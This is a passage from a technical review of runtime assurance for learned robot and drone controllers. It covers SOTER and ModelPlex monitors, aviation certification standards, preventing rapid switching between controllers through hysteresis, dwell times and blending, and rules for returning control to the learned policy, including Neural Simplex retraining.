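3. From any state in $\phi_{safe}$, the backup eventually brings the robot into $\phi_{safer}$ and keeps it there for at least $\Delta$.
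4. From any state in $\phi_{safer}$, no sequence of commands can take the robot out of $\phi_{safe}$ within $2\Delta$.

Every state in $\phi_{safe}$ must be in the recoverable set, not merely safe. For the wheeled robot, defining $\phi_{safe}$ as "not touching the wall" fails the second condition, but "at least the stopping distance away from it" works.

The third condition concerns usefulness and isn't needed for the safety theorem. A stationary wheeled robot is in the largest possible $\phi_{safer}$ only if it is at least 3 cm from the wall. If the backup can only brake and stops the robot 1 cm from the wall, the robot stays there safely but can't reach $\phi_{safer}$.

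Desai and colleagues prove safety by induction on a slightly stronger claim: when the backup is in control, the robot is in $\phi_{safe}$, and when the policy is in control, no commands could take the robot out of $\phi_{safe}$ within the next $\Delta$. The second half is needed when the check over $2\Delta$ fails and control switches to the backup. The robot is still guaranteed to stay in $\phi_{safe}$ for another $\Delta$, and the backup runs at least once in that time. Each module starts with the backup in control, so the initial state only has to be in $\phi_{safe}$.

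The proof assumes nothing about the policy except a known limit on the commands it can issue. Engineers still have to show that the backup and the regions meet the conditions, which Desai and colleagues did with separate reachability tools. This step is easy to get wrong. The backup in their drone's battery module lands the drone, and they define $\phi_{safe}$ as having any charge left. As written, this definition fails the second condition, because a drone high in the air with 1% of its charge may not be able to land. The module's switching test is stricter and reserves enough charge to land from the maximum height, plus the most the drone could use in two periods. If landing takes 12% and two periods take at most 1%, the backup takes over when the charge drops below 13%.

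The timing condition is also easy to violate. Desai and colleagues attribute every crash in their long simulation to the backup running too late after the monitor had switched to it. They expect a real-time operating system to prevent this.

### Combining several modules

SOTER's second theorem covers robots with several modules. If every module is well-formed and no two share a node or an output, the combined system keeps all of their safety guarantees. The proof is short because each module is already safe whatever the rest of the system does, and adding modules only restricts what the rest can do. The drone used three modules, which protected its route planner, its flight along the route and its battery.

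The rule about outputs excludes some common cases. Suppose one module keeps a wheeled robot off the wall and another keeps it from braking too hard when another robot is following it. Both modules need to control the wheels, so the theorem doesn't apply. Engineers have to write one module with both requirements and find a backup controller that satisfies both.

Separate outputs are not always enough either. Suppose a robot arm carries a tray of glasses, and the arm's backup can keep the tray from tipping only if the base brakes no harder than 1 m/s². If the base's backup brakes at 2 m/s², the arm's module is not well-formed, because its backup must work whatever the base does. One solution would be for the base to switch controllers whenever the arm does. Desai and colleagues leave such coordinated switching to future work.

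### Checking the model while the robot runs

All these theorems describe a mathematical model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) introduced a way to check during operation that the real system still behaves like that model. A theorem prover uses the model to derive a formula that compares two successive measurements.

The derivation starts with the question of whether any run of the model leads from the earlier measurement to the later one. The prover can't answer this before the measurements exist, but it can simplify the question. It reduces the endless control loop to a single pass, replaces the equations of motion with their solutions and drops every condition that is always true. This leaves ordinary arithmetic, which the monitor evaluates using the measured values. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, describes this last step as finishing the proof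 at run time.

For the wheeled robot, suppose the policy's command is an acceleration $u$ and the measurements are a time $t$ apart. The formula for the motion is

$$v^+=v+ut,\qquad d^+=d-vt-\tfrac12ut^2,\qquad 0\le t\le 0.1,$$

where the plus signs mark the later measurement. A further condition requires $u$ to be a command that the proved controller could have chosen. If the robot is 0.60 m from the wall and holds a speed of 1 m/s, the next distance reading should be 0.50 m. A reading of 0.48 m means that something is happening that the model leaves out, such as the "wall" moving towards the robot at 0.2 m/s. The robot still has plenty of room to brake, so a monitor that looked only at the gap would have noticed nothing.

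ModelPlex generates three kinds of monitor. The model monitor makes the comparison just described. The controller monitor checks each proposed command before it reaches the motors, much as a Simplex switching condition does. The prediction monitor also checks that the command would be safe if the robot departed from the model by up to a fixed amount before the next decision. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares these monitors with those of Simplex. ModelPlex monitors come with a proof that they are correct, and they check the whole model as well as the controller's choices.

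The exact formula is too strict for a real robot, since no sensor would read exactly 0.50 m. Mitsch and Platzer therefore include sensor error, clock drift and disturbances in the model before deriving the monitor. Allowing for these errors makes small departures from the model harder to detect. If each distance reading can be off by 5 cm, the measured change in distance can be off by 10 cm. A trolley approaching at 0.2 m/s moves only 2 cm in one period, so the model monitor would miss it. Readings taken one second apart would reveal it, because the trolley moves 20 cm in that time and errors in distance and speed can account for at most 15 cm. However, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels a metre during that second.

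Detection also doesn't guarantee recovery, because the model monitor detects a departure only after it has begun. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) gives a conditional guarantee that, in the model, the backup could still recover if it intervened when the violation began. A more basic difficulty is that the backup's safety proof relies on the same model. If the monitor detects a departure because the floor is wet, the backup has to rely on brakes whose behavior the model got wrong.

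The prediction monitor handles this in advance if the departure has a known limit. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no method can guarantee safety if reality may differ from the model by any amount. If the wheeled robot's acceleration may be off by 0.5 m/s² for one period, the required gap at 1 m/s rises from 0.408 m to 0.438 m. If the error persists while the robot brakes, the engineers also have to prove that the backup is safe with the weaker brakes, and the gap becomes 0.548 m.

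Evaluating the finished formula takes little computation, and the monitor can use interval arithmetic so that rounding errors only make it more cautious. Most of the effort goes into the original safety proof. In Mitsch and Platzer's case studies, the proof for a simple water tank took 38 steps, while the proof for a ground robot took 3,350.

### What the proof leaves open

ModelPlex can check only the quantities in the model, so it can't detect a hazard the designers left out, such as a robot following behind.

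The proof relies on numbers that come from physical tests. A theorem prover can't check that a robot brakes at 2 m/s², a rate measured on particular floors with particular tyres and loads. If the test floors don't represent the ones where the robot will work, the robot may be unsafe even though the proof contains no errors. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* outlines a design that also depends on testing, which supplies the calibrated thresholds for the runtime monitor.

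The software that runs on the robot may also differ from the formula. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes a project that extends the proof from the model to an executable program. The project verified its interval arithmetic in one theorem prover and built a verified checker for safety proofs exported from another. This leaves less software that must be trusted without proof, but it can't show that the hardware works, for example that a brake cable is intact.

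Finally, the safety proof doesn't show that the robot is useful. A monitor that never lets the policy act passes it easily.

### What certification asks for

ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is an aviation standard for this architecture. It is mainly for drones, but may also apply to crewed aircraft and aviation ground systems. It lets designers use a component that they have not developed to normal aviation standards, as long as trusted components limit its effects.

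| Component | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Detect behaviour that will take the aircraft out of its safe state; select exactly one source of commands at any time; support switching in both directions |
| Backup | Keep the aircraft within its bounds; have a command ready when the monitor selects it; use only checked data |
| Switch | Obey only the monitor; pass on commands from exactly one source |
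| Input manager | Reject or correct invalid data; compare measurements with known patterns of behaviour |
| Whole system | Account for all delays from sensor reading to completed recovery; avoid harmful jolts when switching; detect and handle failures of the trusted components |

Several of these requirements match steps in the proof. The monitor must predict a violation and act before it happens. The backup must be ready immediately because the proof holds only if it takes control within a limited time. The requirement on delays leads to the kind of calculation that raised the robot's gap to 0.58 m.

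Designers must also work out which states the system protects. A state is protected if at least one backup can keep the aircraft safe starting there and at least one monitor can detect a problem there. The aircraft may use the system only in protected states. This definition doesn't require the monitor and backup to address the same hazard, so an aircraft with a low-battery monitor and a terrain-avoidance backup could count as protected. A separate requirement, that the monitor select a "suitable" backup, has to rule out such mismatches.

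Under the standard, designers first assess what could happen if the policy failed. The severity of that outcome determines how rigorously they must develop the trusted components, which are the monitor, backup and switch. ASTM also warns against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed policy. It recommends, but doesn't require, that designers set an acceptable rate of false alarms and prevent frequent switching. Like SOTER's theorem, the standard allows several runtime assurance systems on one aircraft only if they don't compete for the same output.

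One aim is to let developers upgrade the unverified component after certification with few changes to the approval, much as the original Simplex let factories update their software. For example, developers might be able to retrain a learned policy without changing the certified monitor or backup.

F3269-21 doesn't prescribe an inductive proof or any other verification method, and it doesn't cover how designers integrate hardware and software. Complying with the standard doesn't amount to certification. When ASTM wrote it, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such components. ASTM still listed the 2021 edition as active in 2026.

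The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) differs in also asking for evidence about the learned component itself. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says this evidence should cover areas including the training data, the system's robustness and its performance within a declared operating domain. Developers also have to monitor the system after deployment for declining performance and changes in its data. A developer with a verified backup would therefore still have to explain how the policy was trained and tested.

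*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) lists the four parts of EASA's framework as trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors and safety risk mitigation. A monitor and backup would fit best under risk mitigation. By similar reasoning in EASA's 2026 paper, an AI tool that an aviation organisation uses in its work may not need formal qualification if something independent fully verifies the tool's output.

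Much of the European material is still provisional. The latest final version of EASA's concept paper on AI, Issue 02 (March 2024), covers machine learning that assists people or works under their oversight. The proposed Issue 03, which EASA published on June 3, 2026, adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. The consultation closed on August 12, and EASA still called it a proposed issue in September.

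EASA is also turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it responded to the EU's AI Act with a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to apply this general framework to specific areas of aviation. The proposed Issue 03 is still the relevant EASA concept paper for a drone that flies without human oversight using a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

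## Preventing rapid switching between controllers

The safety proof puts no limit on how often the robot may switch controllers. A robot can obey the switching rule in every control period and still alternate between accelerating and braking several times a second.

### How a single threshold causes chattering

Suppose the monitor uses the same test to switch to the backup and to switch back. The policy acts whenever the gap is at least the worst-case requirement, and the backup acts otherwise. The robot is 0.405 m from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, and its policy always accelerates at 1 m/s².

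| Time | Speed | Gap | Required gap | Controller for the next 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 1.0 m/s | 0.405 m | 0.4075 m | Backup |
| 0.1 s | 0.8 m/s | 0.315 m | 0.2875 m | Policy |
| 0.2 s | 0.9 m/s | 0.230 m | 0.3450 m | Backup |
| 0.3 s | 0.7 m/s | 0.150 m | 0.2350 m | Backup |
| 0.4 s | 0.5 m/s | 0.090 m | 0.1450 m | Backup |
| 0.5 s | 0.3 m/s | 0.050 m | 0.0750 m | Backup |
| 0.6 s | 0.1 m/s | 0.030 m | 0.0250 m | Policy |
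| 0.7 s | 0.2 m/s | 0.015 m | 0.0475 m | Backup |
| 0.8 s | 0 | 0.005 m | 0.0075 m | Backup |

The policy was in control before the first row, so the robot switches controllers five times in 0.7 seconds. It stops 5 mm from the wall.

The controllers switch rapidly because braking reduces the required gap faster than the actual gap. In the first period, the robot moves 9 cm closer to the wall, but slowing down reduces the required gap by 12 cm. The test passes again, the policy accelerates the robot, and the test fails one period later.

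This sequence ends at a wall because the robot comes to a halt, but it can continue indefinitely behind a moving obstacle. Suppose the robot follows a trolley that moves away at a steady 0.5 m/s, and the monitor applies the same test to the speed at which the gap closes. The first 0.8 seconds match the table. The backup then keeps braking, so the robot drops back until the policy regains control and catches up. This cycle repeats every 0.6 seconds with two switches each time, or 12,000 switches an hour.

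Sensor noise can also cause chattering. If the robot's true gap stays within a few millimetres of the threshold and the readings vary by 1 cm, the noise alone can reverse the decision from one period to the next.

### The harm it does

Each switch in the table changes the commanded acceleration by 3 m/s², which jolts the load and wears the motors and brakes. The robot also makes little progress, because the policy controls it for only two of the first eight periods, and both times the backup immediately undoes the result.

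Rapid switching can also undermine the safety guarantee. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) points out that engineers may not have tested their model of the robot with such rapid command changes. The model's errors may then exceed the limits that the guarantee assumes.

Switching can also make a robot unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own. Suppose two controllers steer a robot back to a line. The gentle one accelerates it towards the line at 1 m/s² for every metre of offset, and the sharp one at 4 m/s². The robot crosses the line with a sideways speed of 0.1 m/s. Ignoring friction, it drifts out to 0.1 m under the gentle controller. If the sharp controller then takes over, the robot returns to the line at 0.2 m/s. Repeating this pattern doubles the sideways speed at every crossing. A little damping would make each controller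 stable on its own, but the speed would still grow with this switching pattern.

The usual remedy is to leave enough time between switches. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2013) explains this in terms of energy. Switching adds energy to the system, and stable controllers need time to remove it before the next switch. A Simplex robot may still swing back and forth, but the safety proof guarantees that it stays inside the recoverable set.

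### Zeno behaviour

Zeno behaviour means infinitely many switches in a finite time. A bouncing ball is the standard example. If the first bounce lasts one second and each later bounce lasts half as long as the one before, the ball bounces infinitely many times in two seconds. A model of a robot can behave the same way if its monitor checks the state continuously and can switch controllers at any instant. A simulation that steps from one switch to the next would then never get past the time at which the switches accumulate, and a proof by induction over the switches would not cover anything after that time.

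A fixed control period limits how often the robot can switch controllers, but it doesn't prevent chattering. With a decision every 0.1 seconds, the robot can switch up to ten times a second, which is still severe chattering. A monitor that runs every 0.01 seconds allows up to a hundred switches a second.

### Hysteresis

Hysteresis makes the return condition stricter than the switching condition. If $g(v)$ is the gap that the switching condition requires at speed $v$, the simplest rule is

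$$\text{switch to the backup if } d<g(v),\qquad \text{return to the policy if } d\ge g(v)+m.$$

The margin $m$ has to be wider than the full range of the sensor noise, or the noise can still reverse a switch. With a margin of 10 cm, the robot in the table switches three times instead of five and stops 6.5 cm from the wall. Behind the trolley, the same margin halves the rate to 6,000 switches an hour.

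The drawback is that the backup keeps control in states where the policy could safely act. With a margin of 15 cm, the robot switches controllers only once, but it stops 15.5 cm from the wall and the policy never regains control. The rules for returning control have to prevent this.

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves, for a class of switched systems, that a hysteresis band guarantees a minimum time between switches. The monitored quantity can change only at a limited rate, so it takes time to cross the band. The paper also suggests varying the band's width, since the quantity changes faster in some states than in others.

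A margin of fixed width can be too narrow when the robot moves faster. At 0.2 m/s, the 10 cm margin gave the policy two periods of control. At 1 m/s, the policy would regain control with a gap of 0.5075 m. If the robot then accelerated, the gap one period later would be 0.4025 m, less than the 0.475 m required, and the backup would immediately take over again.

SOTER's inner region, $\phi_{safer}$, is another form of hysteresis. Desai and colleagues say that its fourth condition prevents the robot from switching straight back to the backup, but the condition guarantees the policy only one control period. The largest region that meets this condition contains exactly the states in which SOTER's switching test passes, so a programmer who chose it would have a single threshold again. Desai and colleagues leave the choice to the programmer, noting that a larger inner region and a shorter control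 period give the policy more time in control but can make switching more frequent.

Some designs already return control to the policy only within a region much smaller than the one in which it may act. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, this smaller region is an ellipsoid. Shrinking its threshold by a further 10% or 20% had no systematic effect on how well the mobile robot followed its path in simulation.

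### Minimum dwell time

A dwell time is the minimum time a controller stays in control after a switch. Imposing one on the backup never invalidates the safety proof, because the proof already covers the backup staying in control indefinitely.

Requiring a minimum dwell time in the backup controller reduces performance. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* set the dwell time to 12.45 seconds, the longest its backup took to settle on the path in simulation. On a square course, the learned controller alone averaged 0.73 m/s but strayed up to 1.375 m from the path, beyond the 1 m limit. The Simplex version stayed within 0.71 m but averaged 0.49 m/s, the same as the backup alone. At the backup's top speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot covers about 6 m in 12.45 seconds, and the straights on this course were only 7.5 or 10 m long, so one intervention at a corner could take up most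 of the next straight. The paper attributes the slowdown to both the dwell time and a cautious switching region. On a gently curved course, where the backup was hardly needed, the Simplex version was as fast as the learned controller.

The same group's later robot has no dwell time and returns control as soon as the state enters the ellipsoid. In three outdoor runs with a learned controller, the longest intervention lasted 1.05 seconds. Better backup controllers probably account for some of the improvement. The paper also argues that inside the ellipsoid the system is stable no matter how often it switches. That would require every controller to reduce the same energy-like function, and nobody has shown that the learned one does.

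Forcing the policy to keep control for a minimum dwell time is dangerous. In the second row of the table, the policy has just regained control with the robot 0.315 m from the wall and moving at 0.8 m/s. If the monitor had to leave the policy in control for two periods, the robot would reach 1 m/s with 0.135 m left, and even with full braking it would hit the wall at 0.68 m/s. Hespanha and Morse (1999) similarly warn in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* that if a dwell time keeps the wrong controller in charge of a nonlinear system, the state can grow without limit before the next switch is allowed.

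### Guaranteeing the policy a minimum time

The return condition can guarantee the policy a minimum time in control without delaying the monitor's switch to the backup controller. It must allow a return only when the robot would still be recoverable after $n$ periods of any actions the policy might take.

Suppose the robot is at rest and the policy accelerates at 1 m/s² for a time $nT$, which is the worst it can do. The robot travels $\tfrac12(nT)^2$ and reaches a speed of $nT$. The backup then needs $(nT)^2/4$ to stop. The required gap is therefore

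$$\frac{(nT)^2}{2}+\frac{(nT)^2}{4}=0.75\,(nT)^2 \text{ metres},$$

with $T$ in seconds. For ten periods of 0.1 seconds, the robot travels 0.5 m under the policy and 0.25 m while braking, so it needs 0.75 m.

The monitor keeps checking the ordinary switching condition during those ten periods. While the assumptions hold, the condition can't fail at any of the ten decisions, because after $k$ periods there is still room for $n-k$ more, and the condition requires only one. If something breaks the assumptions, such as a person stepping in front of the robot, the monitor can still switch at once, which a forced dwell time would prevent.

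The gap grows with the square of the time, so a long guarantee requires a large gap. From standstill, a guarantee of two periods requires 3 cm, five periods 19 cm, and twenty periods 3 m. The gap is larger if the robot is moving. At 1 m/s, ten periods require 2.5 m. A trusted speed limit reduces the gap. If the robot can't exceed 0.5 m/s near obstacles, ten periods from standstill require 0.44 m instead of 0.75 m.

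The gatekeeper search that Kim and colleagues describe is a less cautious alternative. With it, a monitor could return control to the policy only when the policy's approved time is at least $n$ periods. A policy that plans to drive away from the wall would then need much less room, provided it acted as predicted.

### Average dwell time

A fixed dwell time prohibits two quick switches even if the robot has gone an hour without any. Average dwell time allows occasional bursts. If $N_\sigma(t,\tau)$ is the number of switches between times $\tau$ and $t$, Hespanha and Morse require that

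$$N_\sigma(t,\tau)\le N_0+\frac{t-\tau}{\tau_D}$$

for every such interval. Here $\tau_D$ is the average dwell time, and $N_0$, the chatter bound, sets the size of the permitted bursts. With $N_0=4$ and $\tau_D=1$ s, the robot may switch four times in quick succession but no more than 14 times in any ten seconds. According to *Stabilizing switching signals* (2017), $N_0=1$ gives an ordinary dwell time and $N_0=0$ allows no switches at all.

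Hespanha and Morse prove that switching among stable linear systems is stable if the average dwell time is long enough, whatever the chatter bound. In the steering example, a switch can multiply the energy by up to four, so if each controller alone halved the energy every second, the switches would have to be more than two seconds apart on average. A value that guarantees stability as a fixed dwell time may not guarantee it as an average. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample.

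The theorem requires every controller to be stable by itself, which nobody has proved for a typical learned policy. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) covers systems with some unstable parts, including one that remains stable despite spending more time in its unstable parts than in its stable ones. But that result is for linear systems, and a neural network is not linear. For a Simplex robot, average dwell time is therefore mainly a way to limit wear and jolting.

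The monitor must never delay a switch to the backup, so it can enforce the inequality only by delaying the return to the learned policy. One way is to keep a count of the switches still allowed. The count starts at $N_0$, drops by one with each switch, and rises by one every $\tau_D$, but never above $N_0$. The monitor may return control to the policy only when the count is at least two, so that at least one switch to the backup remains available afterward.

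The following table applies these rules to the robot that starts 0.405 m from the wall. The switching condition is the same in every row.

| Rule for returning control | Switches | Time of last switch | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold in both directions | 5 | 0.7 s | 0.5 cm |
| Hysteresis of 10 cm | 3 | 0.6 s | 6.5 cm |
| Hysteresis of 15 cm | 1 | 0 s | 15.5 cm |
| Backup stays for at least 0.5 s | 5 | 1.6 s | 0.5 cm |
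| Average dwell time of 1 s, chatter bound of 4 | 9 | 5.1 s | 0.5 cm |
| Room for ten free periods | 1 | 0 s | 15.5 cm |

The two time-based rules only spread the switches out. The average dwell time rule produces more switches, because the robot approaches the wall in small lurches two seconds apart. The distance-based rules reduce the number of switches but keep the policy from working close to the wall.

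### Blending and smaller corrections

Another remedy is to avoid abrupt switches by mixing the two commands. If $h$ measures how far the robot is from the edge of the recoverable set, the blended command is

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{policy}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}.$$

$\lambda$ rises from almost zero far from the edge, where the policy has nearly full control, to one at the edge, where the backup has full control. The designer sets how early the backup's share begins to grow by choosing $\beta$.

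For the robot, let $h$ be the gap that would remain after an emergency stop, and let $\beta$ be 10 per metre. If the policy always commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², the robot accelerates at 0.59 m/s² when $h$ is 20 cm, holds its speed when $h$ is 11 cm, and brakes at 0.82 m/s² when $h$ is 5 cm. The motion is smooth, but the backup interferes with safe commands. The policy can't move the robot forward from a standstill less than 11 cm from the wall, whereas under the one-period switching rule it could start from as close as 7.5 mm.

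The usual safety proof for blending assumes that the mixture changes continuously, so it can fail with a control period of 0.1 seconds. For example, at 1 m/s with $h$ equal to 2 cm, the blend brakes at 1.46 m/s², and one period later the robot has 5 mm less distance than it needs to stop. Measuring $h$ from the one-period switching boundary instead fixes this. The backup then has full control beyond that boundary, and inside it any command is permitted, including the blend, so the proof for switching already covers it.

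Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, used blending to keep a piloted drone inside a virtual box at over 100 km/h, with all the computation on a 10-gram microcontroller. In simulation, a filter that solved an optimisation problem began to oscillate near the boundary when tuned to allow a fast approach, but blending did not. An earlier version of their method tended to get stuck near the boundary, so they recommend a backup controller that moves the drone away from it.

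Later flights on a modified F-16 show that blending doesn't always prevent oscillation. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a test pilot tried to push the aircraft above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and below a floor of 18,700 feet. It stayed within both limits but bounced gently up and down near them as $\lambda$ rose and fell. Giving the backup a larger share near the limits would have reduced the bouncing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control there. The system also intervened earlier than necessary near the floor. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) reduces this kind of unnecessary intervention with a formula for the smallest backup share that satisfies its safety constraint.

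Blending can also combine two good commands into a bad one. If the policy steers left around a post and the backup steers right, an equal mixture drives the robot straight at the post. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* gives such conflicts as one reason blended controllers are hard to certify.

Filters that make the smallest safe correction can also chatter. In simulations by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, a filter that minimised only its next correction chattered even though its model was almost exact. It let the system come very close to the limit and then had to correct sharply. Their alternative minimises the total correction over several future steps, so it intervenes earlier and more gently.

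They tested both versions on a small drone whose controller kept commanding it past a position limit. Looking ten steps ahead reduced the oscillation near the limit from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm, and the largest correction fell by about a third. But the filter changed 194 of 497 commands instead of 76, and in simulation the longer horizon increased computing time by about 60%. This version can't supervise a human pilot, because the filter has to predict the controller's next ten commands by simulating it.

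## Returning control to the learned policy

Hysteresis and dwell times determine how soon the policy may regain control, but they depend only on the robot's state or a clock, not on why the backup took over. Suppose a loose connector freezes the policy's camera image while the robot drives towards a wall. The backup stops the robot and then reverses until there is plenty of room. The robot's state is now safe enough for the policy to return, but the policy still receives the old image and would drive at the wall again.

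The safety proof concerns only the state, because it allows for a policy that makes the worst possible choice in every period. Engineers have to judge the policy separately, because an unfit policy gets no work done and causes extra takeovers, each of which relies on the brakes, the sensors and the model.

### Who or what decides

According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the complex controller in the original Simplex design stayed disabled after an unrecoverable action until a person re-enabled it. That suited software upgrades, where a switch usually meant that the new program had a bug someone had to fix. But a learned policy may trigger a switch just by driving a little too fast near a shelf, and the robot would be useless if every switch ended its task.

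| Return rule | Test of the robot's state | Test of the policy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent switch-off | None needed | None; the policy is out | The task ends unless the backup can finish it |
| Automatic return | Return condition | None | The policy may repeat its mistake |
| Return after a diagnosis | Return condition | Checks that a known fault has gone | Unknown faults pass |
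| Human authorisation | Return condition | A person's judgement | Delay and workload |

A sensible system uses several of these rules, depending on what caused the switch to the backup. If a person stepped in front of the robot, the switch doesn't indicate a fault in the policy, which can resume once the path is clear. If the network missed its deadline, the monitor can run it without giving it control and require, say, 50 on-time outputs in a row before switching back. If the brakes were weaker than the model predicted, the backup's proof is in doubt, and neither controller should move the robot until somebody has inspected it.

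Human authorisation takes a lot of operator time in a large fleet. If each of 50 robots requests it twice an hour and each request takes a minute, the operators have 100 minutes of work every hour. They also need information that the monitor may not have recorded, such as the camera image at the moment of the switch. Without it, they can confirm only that the robot has room to move, which the monitor has already checked.

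ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots (revised in 2025), also treats stops differently according to their cause. A person triggers an emergency stop, and a person has to reset it. The reset permits a restart but must not cause one. A safety sensor can trigger a protective stop, for example when somebody enters a monitored area. In some installations, the robot may then resume automatically, provided nobody could still be inside the area undetected. These rules govern when a robot may move again, but designers still have to decide which controller starts after a reset, and the backup is the safer choice.

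### The return rules of SOTER and Neural Simplex

SOTER, the robot programming framework, returns control automatically when the robot enters the inner region $\phi_{safer}$. The test accounts for every command the policy could issue. For their drone's flight module, Desai and colleagues chose the largest inner region their conditions allow, which gives almost no hysteresis but returns control early. On a test course, the drone took 14 seconds with SOTER switching between controllers, compared with 24 seconds with the backup alone and 10 seconds with the unverified controller alone, which could collide.

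In 104 hours of simulated flight, SOTER switched to a backup 109 times, and the unverified controllers were in control more than 96% of the time. On average, a backup therefore kept control for no more than about 2.3 minutes.

Phan and colleagues proposed two return rules for Neural Simplex, a version of the architecture for neural network controllers. One rule predicts what this particular policy would do. Let $f$ be the model of the robot, $\pi$ the policy, and $F(x,u)$ true if the monitor would reject command $u$ in state $x$. Starting from the current state $x_0$, the monitor simulates $x_{k+1}=f(x_k,\pi(x_k))$ and returns control only if

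$$F(x_k,\pi(x_k))\ \text{is false for}\ k=0,1,\dots,T.$$

Suppose the wheeled robot is standing 0.155 m from the wall. If its policy would accelerate towards the wall at 1 m/s², the simulation predicts a rejected command after 0.4 seconds, so a monitor that simulates ten periods ahead does not return control. If the policy would reverse away from the wall, the monitor can return control immediately, whereas SOTER's rule does not distinguish between the two policies.

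The simulation must model everything the policy takes as input, which is a serious problem if the input is a camera image. Phan and colleagues also offer a simpler rule that returns control when the robot is far enough from the switching boundary. They used it on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. The rover had to stay at least 0.2 m from obstacles, needed another 0.2 m to brake from top speed, and had a 1 cm allowance for gaps between its sensors. The return rule added five periods of travel at top speed, or 0.4 m, so the policy regained control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away.

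That distance applies in every direction and at every speed. The rover is 0.2 m wide, so the policy could never regain control in a passage narrower than about 1.8 m, even if the rover stayed exactly in the middle. Phan and colleagues found that the system's behaviour was not very sensitive to the exact margin or simulation length, but they tested the rover in only one fixed field of 12 round obstacles.

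### Retraining the policy while the backup is in control

Neural Simplex also retrains the policy to make it less likely to need the backup again. While the backup is in control, the policy runs in shadow mode, receiving measurements and proposing commands without controlling the motors. The software simulates each proposed command for one control period and records the result as a training example. The example receives a large penalty if the monitor would have rejected the command, and the usual reward for progress otherwise.

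Phan and colleagues started the rover from 10,000 random positions. The backup took over in 456 of the runs and controlled the rover for a total of 70,974 steps. Each of those steps also produced one update to the policy. They then tested successive versions of the policy from the same 1,000 starting positions, stopping a run as soon as the policy proposed an unrecoverable action.

| Retraining updates | Runs with an unrecoverable action | Runs that timed out | Runs that reached the target |
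|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

The retraining worked better than 3 million further steps of ordinary training, probably because the examples came from the parts of the obstacle field where the policy had failed. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the table doesn't show how well the improvement would carry over to another room. The time-outs also rose before they fell, so a partly retrained policy can be safer and yet get stuck more often.

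A second experiment used a simulated artificial pancreas, which controls a diabetic patient's blood sugar by delivering insulin. The backup controller can only switch the insulin pump off, because nothing can remove insulin already delivered. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the policy. The backup intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

The backup's commands are known to be safe, but a policy trained only on them never learns that its own choices were bad. In an inverted pendulum experiment, Phan and colleagues replaced each unrecoverable action with the backup's action and trained the policy on the replacement. After a million steps, the policy still proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. It no longer proposed any in the test runs when they trained it on the rejected actions with a penalty.

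In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) nevertheless successfully trained a policy on its backup's commands. The policy, called the student, keeps learning on the real robot. When the backup, called the teacher, takes over, its commands replace the student's in the stored experience from which the student learns. The student had several advantages over the pendulum policy: it was already trained in simulation, its reward directly favoured states well inside the safe region, and part of its command came from a fixed controller based on a physical model.

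The teacher returns control after a set number of periods. Let $V$ measure the robot's distance from the teacher's target, and suppose the teacher reduces $V$ to at most a fraction $\beta$ of its previous value in each period. If $V$ starts at $V_0$ and must fall to $\delta$, the teacher needs

$$\tau\ge\frac{\ln(\delta/V_0)}{\ln\beta}$$

periods, rounded up. If $\beta$ is 0.8, for example, ten periods reduce $V$ by 89%. The switching rule counts periods instead of testing the state, so a robot whose dynamics differ from the model by more than the proof allows may get its student back before it has recovered. A state test at the end of the count would prevent this.

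Cao and colleagues tested the method on a real quadruped, with the teacher keeping control for ten periods each time it took over. They had trained the student in simulation to walk at 0.6 m/s but commanded 0.35 m/s on the robot. Without the teacher, the student broke the safety limits. With it, the robot stayed within them in the first 15-second episode and in the later episodes they plotted. After 20 episodes, or five minutes of walking, they turned the teacher off, and the student walked safely by itself for 15 seconds. This is encouraging evidence of fast learning, but the test was far too short to justify removing the teacher.

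*Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025) applies the same student-and-teacher design outdoors. It stores the teacher's recoveries from the edge of the safe region so that the student can learn from them. It also considers teachers that cannot bring the robot back to the region where the student learns for itself. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) tests retraining on an electricity grid controller that already worked well. In one configuration, the original and retrained controllers both always converged, but the retrained one converged about 11% faster.

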